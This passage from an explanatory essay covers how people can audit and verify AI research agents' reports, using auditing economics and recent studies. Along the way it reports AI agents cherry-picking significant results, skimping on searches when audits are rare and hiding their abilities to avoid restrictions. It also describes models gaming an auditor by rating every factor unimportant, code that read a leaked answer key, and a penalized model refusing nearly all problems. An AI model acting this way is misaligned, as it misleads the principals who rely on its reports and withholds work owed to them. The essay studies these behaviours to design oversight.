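The agentic bootstrap is cheaper than replay. Miao and colleagues paid about $1.68 per run and $100 for the whole question, and could then use the same pool of runs to judge any number of reports. At the same price per run, replay with 640 re-runs would cost about $1,075 for a single result. The bootstrap also works when the principal can't reset the agent that wrote the report, for example when a consultant did the analysis or a company sells only the finished product.

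Its weakness is that the m-value depends on which agents are in the pool. Adding agents with extreme views against immigration would make extreme negative results look more ordinary, without any change in the data. Miao and colleagues found that a pool built with another company's model gave similar m-values. However, the effect of stated beliefs seems to be fading. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment, they reproduced the effect with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not with the newer Sonnet 5.5 or Luna. Luna still selected significant results in the simulated trials.

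### Did the experiments contribute?

Many research agents report a score instead of a p-value. Suppose an agent says it ran 87 experiments and produced a program that is 20% faster. The principal may wonder whether the improvement is real and whether the experiments contributed to it. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the Discovery Certification Protocol, which tests these two questions separately.

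To find out whether the improvement is real, an evaluator scores the agent's final product on data the agent has never seen. The agent must commit to one product before anyone learns the scores. If it picked the luckiest of 87 versions, the luck shouldn't carry over to the new data.

Next, fresh agents with the same model, tools and budget attempt the task. They receive the original starting information and every web page that the first agent saw, but not the history of its run, and they can't make new measurements. If any of them produces a result that scores about as well, by any method, the first agent could have reached its score without experiments, though it may still have run them. The score alone is then no evidence that the experiments were necessary.

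If every fresh agent fails, the number of attempts limits how often such agents could succeed. With *n* failures and a 1% allowance for error, the success rate is at most

$$1 - 0.01^{1/n}$$

which is 4.7% for 96 failures. A rare success can still go unseen. If one fresh agent in 100 could reach the score, 96 attempts would include a success only 62% of the time.

An optional third test measures the effect of the experimental results directly. Agents continue from the same point in the original run. Half receive the true measurements and half receive neutral messages with no information about results.

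Ning and colleagues applied the protocol to two tasks based on real data, one about yacht hulls and one about radar signals. In each, an agent had to say how well 16 versions of a data-processing method would perform. It knew two of the answers, could measure eight and had to predict the other six. None of 96 fresh agents matched the original score in either task. No agents matched it with neutral messages either, but with true measurements, 9 of 30 did in the yacht task and 16 of 30 in the radar task.

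Ning and colleagues still classify the third test as inconclusive in both tasks, because the estimated effects were too uncertain to meet the standard they had set in advance and the supporting checks were incomplete or unclear. The tasks also favored agents with measurements, because the evaluator copied the measured values directly into those agents' answers. Even with true measurements, most agents in the yacht task fell short of the original score, so the original score was partly due to luck.

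The protocol reached different verdicts in other cases. An agent that tuned a database passed all three tests after cutting the database's work by 89%. In a packing puzzle, a fresh agent found two solutions good enough to refute the claim that experiments were needed. The full database audit took 504 agent sessions and cost $61 with an inexpensive model. But Ning and colleagues ran all these audits themselves and issued no formal certificates, which their protocol reserves for an independent authority.

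### What re-running cannot detect

A selection multiplier of 1 means that the agent's choice didn't depend on the result, but the choice may still have been wrong. Suppose the agent always counts bleeds that happened before the patient took either drug. It will make the same mistake on every sample, so replay will leave the p-value unchanged. The agentic bootstrap won't correct the mistake either if all the agents make it and the reviewers miss it.

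Re-running an analysis also can't fix false data. If someone invented part of the hospital's records, every sample will contain invented records. AI reviewers may also miss the fabrication. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), agents reviewed a manuscript whose made-up results all ended in the same digits, and only one of the 16 combinations of model and software caught it. Even with genuine data, a correct p-value doesn't show that the drugs caused the bleeds, since doctors may prescribe both drugs to sicker patients.

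People can select results too. A company might run its agent 20 times on the hospital's data and send only the most striking report. Replaying a single run would then underestimate the selection, because it leaves out the company's choice among the 20 reports. The team would have to repeat the whole procedure, with 20 runs on every sample, which it can do only if the company discloses what it did.

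Replay also requires the original model to remain available. Providers withdraw old models, and a newer one may select results differently. A principal who might want to replay an analysis should therefore do so soon after receiving the report and keep the exact prompt, data and software settings.

Finally, these corrections apply only to reported numbers. If the agent searches the hospital's files and answers "none found", there is no p-value to correct, and further runs may all miss the same record.

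## How often to check, and who should check

To check a null report, the drug-safety team has to examine the work behind it. Suppose it costs $20 to audit a report by comparing the agent's log with the approved plan. That is more than three times the extra $6 the agent spends on a thorough search, so auditing every report would be poor value. The team wants to audit just often enough that the agent doesn't gain by skimping.

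### The audit rate

A cursory search saves the agent $6. Suppose an agent caught running one loses $60. If the team audits a share *q* of reports, chosen at random, an agent that skimps loses 60*q* on average, so skimping stops being profitable when *q* reaches 10%. In general,

$$q \ge \frac{g}{(a-f)\,L}$$

where *g* is what the agent saves by skimping, *L* is what it loses if caught, *a* is the chance that an audit catches a cursory search, and *f* is the chance that it wrongly condemns a thorough one.

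| Loss if caught | Cursory searches an audit catches | Thorough searches it condemns | Share of reports to audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| $60 | 80% | 0% | 12.5% |
| $60 | 80% | 5% | 13.3% |
| $9 | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| $9 | 80% | 0% | 83% |

In the $9 rows, the agent can lose only its fee. If the fee were below $6, even auditing every report would not deter it. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents and traces it to a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker, who treated criminals as weighing the gain from a crime against the chance and severity of punishment.

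Auditing at a rate of 10% costs the team $2 per search. The cheapest contract in the payment example, a bonus for verified finds, left the agent a rent of $3 per search, so auditing is slightly cheaper. But if the agent can lose only its $9 fee, audits cost $13 per search, and the bonus is much cheaper.

The team could get around this limit by paying the agent $60 for passing an audit and nothing otherwise. With a 10% audit rate, a thorough agent would average $6 and a cursory one would get nothing. But the team could save more by paying $600 and auditing 1% of reports, or $6,000 and auditing 0.1%. *Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, proves that for this reason there is no best contract with random audits. A best contract does exist if whoever pays the agent can't commit to an audit rate, or if an audited agent can never earn more than an unaudited one. Under the second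 restriction, the drug team would spend the least by paying about $11 and auditing 55% of reports, for a total of about $22 per search.

An audit also has to examine the agent's work, because the answer alone is too little evidence of effort. Suppose the auditor ignores the log, searches the files again without error, and penalizes the agent for any record it missed. At a prior of 40%, a cursory search misses a record 28% of the time (*a*) and a thorough one 4% of the time (*f*), so the team must audit 42% of reports. At a prior of 4%, these rates fall to 2.8% and 0.4%, and even auditing every report is not enough.

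### Which reports to audit

The standard economic model of this choice, costly state verification, comes from a 1979 paper by Robert Townsend. A borrower knows how much his project earned, and the lender can find out only by paying for a check. In the basic model, the best contract is ordinary debt. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender checks only if the borrower says he can't pay. A borrower gains nothing by falsely claiming that he can pay, so checking borrowers who say they can pay would waste money.

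A research agent's "none found" is like a borrower's "I can't pay", because it saves the agent work and comes without proof. A reported find comes with a record number that the team can look up, so the team can limit its audits to null reports. A cursory search produces a null report 88% of the time, so auditing 11.4% of null reports is enough to deter cursory searching. Since honest, thorough agents find nothing in 64% of searches, the team audits about 7% of all searches. This costs an average of $1.45 per search, compared with $2 if the team audited regardless of the result.

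A principal who checks only positive claims, because they are easier to check, may encourage the agent to make fewer of them. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect in a setting where a language model answers a question and rates how much each part of the input influenced its answer. An auditor tests some of these ratings by replacing one part of the input several times and counting how often the answer changes. A few tests give only a rough estimate, so even an honest rating usually loses some points. If the auditor concentrates on the parts that the model rated as important, the model scores best by rating every part as unimportant, because the auditor then checks nothing.

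Suppose the auditor instead pays a bonus for every part that the model rates as important and the auditor tests, whatever the test finds. This creates the opposite problem. In an example about hiring, a model that maximizes its score would give a candidate's identity a rating of 0.39 when it had no influence at all. The remedy is to reserve some audits that don't depend on the report:

$$\sigma_j = \alpha w_j + (1-\alpha)\,k\,\frac{p_j}{\sum_l p_l}$$

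Here *σ*<sub>j</sub> is the expected number of audits of part *j*, *p*<sub>j</sub> is the model's rating of that part, *k* is the total number of audits, *α* is the share reserved, and *w*<sub>j</sub> is a fixed positive number. With such a floor, honesty has a higher payoff than reporting nothing. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues told five commercial models the payoffs, the models almost always switched between honesty and silence as the audit rule changed. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends adding random audits to those triggered by warning signs, so that agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

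### If the team cannot bind itself to audit

A 10% audit rate works only if the team keeps to it. Once every search is thorough, each audit costs $20 and confirms what the team already believes. The team is then tempted to stop auditing, but stopping would make skimping profitable again.

Suppose catching a cursory search is worth $400. A $20 audit is then worthwhile only if at least 20/400 = 5% of searches are cursory. The agent gains from skimping only if the team audits fewer than 10% of reports. The only combination in which neither side would gain by changing its behavior is an agent that skimps 5% of the time and a team that audits 10% of reports.

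Each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs. Doubling the penalty to $120 halves the audit rate to 5%, but the agent still skimps 5% of the time because the team responds to the harsher penalty by checking less. Cheaper audits reduce skimping. If an audit costs $10, the rate falls to 2.5%. The version in Agarwal and colleagues also includes the harm of auditing honest work. If each such audit cost the drug team another $20 in delay, skimping would rise to 40/420, or 9.5%.

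When 5% of searches are cursory, the risk after a null report is 8%, which is within the 10% that the team tolerates. The team can rely on null reports only if at least 89% of searches are thorough. If catching a cursory search were worth less than $180, the agent would skimp on more than 11% of searches.

Committing to the 10% audit rate would save the team $18 per search. It would spend $2 on audits and have no cursory searches, whereas without the commitment it loses an average of $20 to audits and undetected cursory searches. The team could commit by having a program randomly choose which reports to audit and by paying an outside auditor in advance for a fixed number of audits.

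Agents in training may never settle at these rates. Agarwal and colleagues show that the balance is generally unstable when both sides learn gradually, so they had a program keep adjusting the rewards while one small language model wrote code and another checked it. This reduced hallucinations in the code by up to 52%. Penalizing bad work can also teach an agent to avoid work altogether. In comparison runs that trained only the coding model, it learned to decline nearly every problem.

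### What an AI agent can lose

The $60 stands for any consequence that makes future skimping less likely. Rejecting a report can do this if the provider charges only for accepted work, and replacing the agent can do it if the provider loses business. A principal can also restrict an agent's permission to use tools or computing next time (Tian 2026, *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*).

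Retraining changes the model directly. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behavior more likely, so the agent need not think about rewards.

In many ordinary cases, getting caught skimping has no consequences. The hospital rejects the report, but it has already paid its subscription, the provider never hears about the problem, and the next run starts from the same parameters with no memory of the last one. If the provider hears about only one in 20 of the skimped searches that are caught, a $60 loss falls to $3 on average, which is too little for any audit rate to deter skimping. Penalties also don't help if the team chose a low effort setting, or if the agent stopped because it could not open the remaining files.

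The team could tell the agent in its instructions that an audit may follow. In several experiments, including Malenfant's game with a price on each query, models responded to payoffs stated in their instructions. But these results don't show that a warning would make an agent search 10,000 records more thoroughly.

Even when audits don't deter the agent from skimping, they correct the reports they cover and measure how often it skimps. If 26 randomly chosen audits all find thorough work, the team can be 95% confident that at least 89% of searches are thorough, provided that the audits are accurate. These audits cost $520 in total and have to be repeated when the model or its settings change.

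### Checking less as trust grows

A team that uses the same provider for months can reward good work with lighter duties. *Trust with Evidence* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) studies an agent on a fixed wage who must work in each period to learn which of two answers is right. The agent dislikes work and also prefers one answer regardless of the truth, like a visa officer prejudiced against some applicants. He has evidence only if he did the work. The principal can pay to see the evidence, fire him, or let him work less in later periods.

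The principal does best by checking less often each time a check confirms that the agent complied. While trust is low, she checks both answers, because the agent might otherwise skip the work and give the answer he likes less to avoid suspicion. Later she checks only the answer he prefers.

No matter how little checking costs, the principal always does better by eventually letting the agent shirk. Suppose a provider charges a drug team $9 for each search, and a thorough search costs the provider $6 while a cursory one costs nothing. If ten more thorough searches are due and the team would dismiss a provider caught skimping, the provider stands to lose $30 of profit, so the team must audit 20% of reports to offset the $6 saved by skimping. If the team allows the last two searches to be cursory, the provider stands to lose $42, and auditing about 14% is enough. Allowing those two cursory searches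 lowers the audit rate for every thorough search before them, and the team has no reason to audit the cursory ones. Ahmadzadeh calls this buildup of savings snowballing.

The drug team could allow the quick searches when a pair of drugs has a prior below about 14%, because even a cursory search that finds nothing is reassuring enough for those pairs.

If the agent is strongly biased, a series of unchecked answers in the direction he prefers leads to more checks and can end in his dismissal, even if he complied throughout. By this logic, the team should become more likely to audit after each unaudited "none found". This assumes that the agent has a stake in his future workload, which is true of a provider on a flat fee but not of a language model that starts each run afresh.

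### What an agent can hide but cannot fake

An agent that can read scanned pages can pretend that it can't, but an agent that can't read them will fail a test on scanned notes. Economists call this asymmetry partial verification. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds a theory of AI agents on it, in which a more capable agent can imitate a less capable one but not the reverse.

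When the principal knows neither what an agent can do nor how far its aims differ from hers, the value of testing before deployment depends on how ability and alignment are related. If more capable agents are also better aligned with her, testing lets her do as well as if she knew both facts, because capable agents gain wider permissions by proving their ability. If more capable agents are more biased, testing is futile, because they would hide their ability whenever showing it led to tighter restrictions. She can then do no better than give every agent the same permissions.

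For the drug team, a good result on planted notes proves that the agent can find them, but a bad one may mean either that it couldn't or that it didn't try. The team should therefore avoid rewarding poor results, for instance by exempting an agent from scanned pages because it failed a test on them. Logs have the same asymmetry if software outside the agent writes them and the agent chooses which parts to show, because it can leave out pages it read but can't show pages it never opened.

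### Checking a proposal

When the agent recommends one of several options, the principal may have to pay to learn what that option is worth. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) adds this cost to Kleinberg and Kleinberg's model, in which the principal accepts or rejects a proposal. It also lets the agent lie about the option's value.

In the earlier search for a substitute for drug B, each of the ten candidates could be worth anything from 0 to 1 to the team. Suppose each inspection subtracts 0.1 from the team's gain. If the team inspects the agent's proposal and accepts it only if it is worth at least 0.72, its net gain averages 0.73. Without the agent, the team would average about 0.55 by inspecting candidates itself. But if each inspection subtracts 0.4, using the agent yields at most 0.45, and the team does better to pick a candidate at random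 without inspecting it, which yields 0.50.

Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that each approach can fall arbitrarily far short of the best possible result. If consulting the agent is free, the better of the two always achieves at least a third of that result, and at least half if all inspections also cost the same.

### Checkers who run the work

The best person to check a report is often someone who has already worked on the question, like the researchers who graded papers for Kirgis and colleagues. But people also decide how hard to check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives a numerical example in which an employee would get a task right 75% of the time, and an AI system would get it right 65% of the time with almost no effort from the employee. The employee does all the work of completing or checking the task, but the institution loses more if the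 result is wrong, so handing the task to the AI can suit the employee and harm the institution. A hospital should be wary of letting the person whose time the agent saved decide whether to audit its work.

AI checkers are cheap. The largest test of them so far is a study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, an online platform for discussing research papers. Maier (2026) summarizes the study in his newsletter article *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, shared their code and data, and reviewed one another's work. In the final week, one laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or about four cents each.

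Referees that read only the text could barely tell sound papers from flawed ones. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those disclosed the limitation. According to the journal's agent editor, such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". If half of all drafts had such a flaw, an objection from one of these referees would raise the chance of a flaw from 50% to only 52%. If audits of searches were no better at telling good work from bad, *a* − *f* would be about 6%, and no audit rate could deter an agent with $60 to lose.

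Checkers did much better when they examined or ran the code. When the referees were unavailable, the editor read the code of three submissions and within 15 minutes found that the code didn't match the claims in any of them. One of the programs looked up the answer key. After the editor's warning, another agent audited its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew the submission. Its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% without the leak.

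A guest editor also turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the deposited data. The main conclusion failed in 77 of the 156 cases where the referee had called the criticism major, and in 24 of the 120 called minor. The criticisms were therefore useful as suggestions of what to test.

But running the code doesn't show whether a result was interpreted correctly. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect, the same mistake as reading "none found" as "none exists". Most of the experiments also used small language models, which made them easy to re-run.

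Tests of code review support the same conclusion. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found no model that reviewed code reliably. Lenient models accepted most wrong code, and strict ones rejected about half of the correct code. The drug team's checker should therefore have access to the files so it can repeat the logged queries and open some of the records.

### Why a second opinion may add little

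Two checkers built on similar models often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this with AI judges that had to pick the better of two answers. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ* (0 if their errors are unrelated, 1 if they always err together), they provide about as much independent evidence as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

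judges whose errors are unrelated. The table shows the results on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 smaller open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| 3 Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
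| All 6 Gemini, GPT, Claude and Grok models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All 11 models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Choosing models from three different companies did not make their errors independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 all made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which would count against all three models. Adding the weaker models made the evidence more independent, but the three strongest models still had the most accurate majority vote, so a checker's accuracy matters as well as its independence.

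Suppose two agents each search the drug team's files thoroughly, each misses a record 10% of the time, and both find nothing. If their errors were independent, both would miss an existing record 1% of the time, and the risk that one exists would fall from 6% after the first report to 0.7% after the second. With an error correlation *ρ* and a miss rate *m*, the chance that both miss it is

$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

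which is 6% when *ρ* is 0.56. The second report then lowers the risk only from 6% to 4%. Correlations measured on judging may not carry over to searching, so this is only an illustration.

Other studies find shared errors, though their figures aren't directly comparable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Part of that correlation would exist with any set of models, because even forecasters who reason independently miss the same surprises. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automated judge and found that both erred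 in the same places.

A different model may still be worth using. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, a mixed pair of reviewers found more errors than two reviews by the original model, but not significantly more than two by the strongest outside model. The gain may therefore have come from the outside model's ability rather than its difference from the original. A cheap outside model did no better than the original model reviewing its own work in a new session.

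To deter cursory searches, the team should audit more reports rather than audit the same reports twice. If one audit catches 80% of cursory searches, the team must audit 12.5% of reports at $20 each, or $2.50 per search. Even if a second, fully independent auditor raised the catch rate to 96%, the team would still have to audit 10.4% of reports at $40 each, or $4.17 per search. A second audit makes more sense for a single report when a lot depends on it.

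### A rival paid to find faults

The team could also pay someone to prove the agent wrong. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, study a reader who must choose between two actions and hears from one or two sources that know the truth. The sources want opposite actions and can misstate the facts, but larger misstatements carry larger penalties. The second source can expose the first one's distortions but can also add its own.

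Sanesi and Vaccari find that a second source helps the reader if that source loses enough by misreporting. However, a very skeptical reader can sometimes learn almost everything from a single source and would then be worse off with two. Better decisions for the reader can also leave her and the sources worse off in total, because the action that is best for her may harm the sources more than it helps her.

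The alphaXiv referees objected to sound and flawed drafts alike, which shows what can happen when there is no penalty for a bad objection. The drug team can avoid this by paying only for proof, such as the number of a record that the agent missed. Suppose a rival's thorough search costs it $6 and finds 90% of missed records. If the risk after a null report is 10%, the rival has a 9% chance of success, so a bounty of $67 just covers its costs. At that price, a well-informed rival would search only when the risk exceeds the team's limit. The team would not need to audit the rival, because it pays only for finds that anyone can check.

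The bounty has to be larger when the rival tends to make the same errors as the agent. If the agent searched thoroughly and the rival's errors have a correlation of 0.56 with the agent's, the rival would find only about 40% of the records the agent missed, and the bounty would have to be about $150. The team would get more for its money from a rival who searches differently, such as a retired pharmacist who remembers the old brand names.
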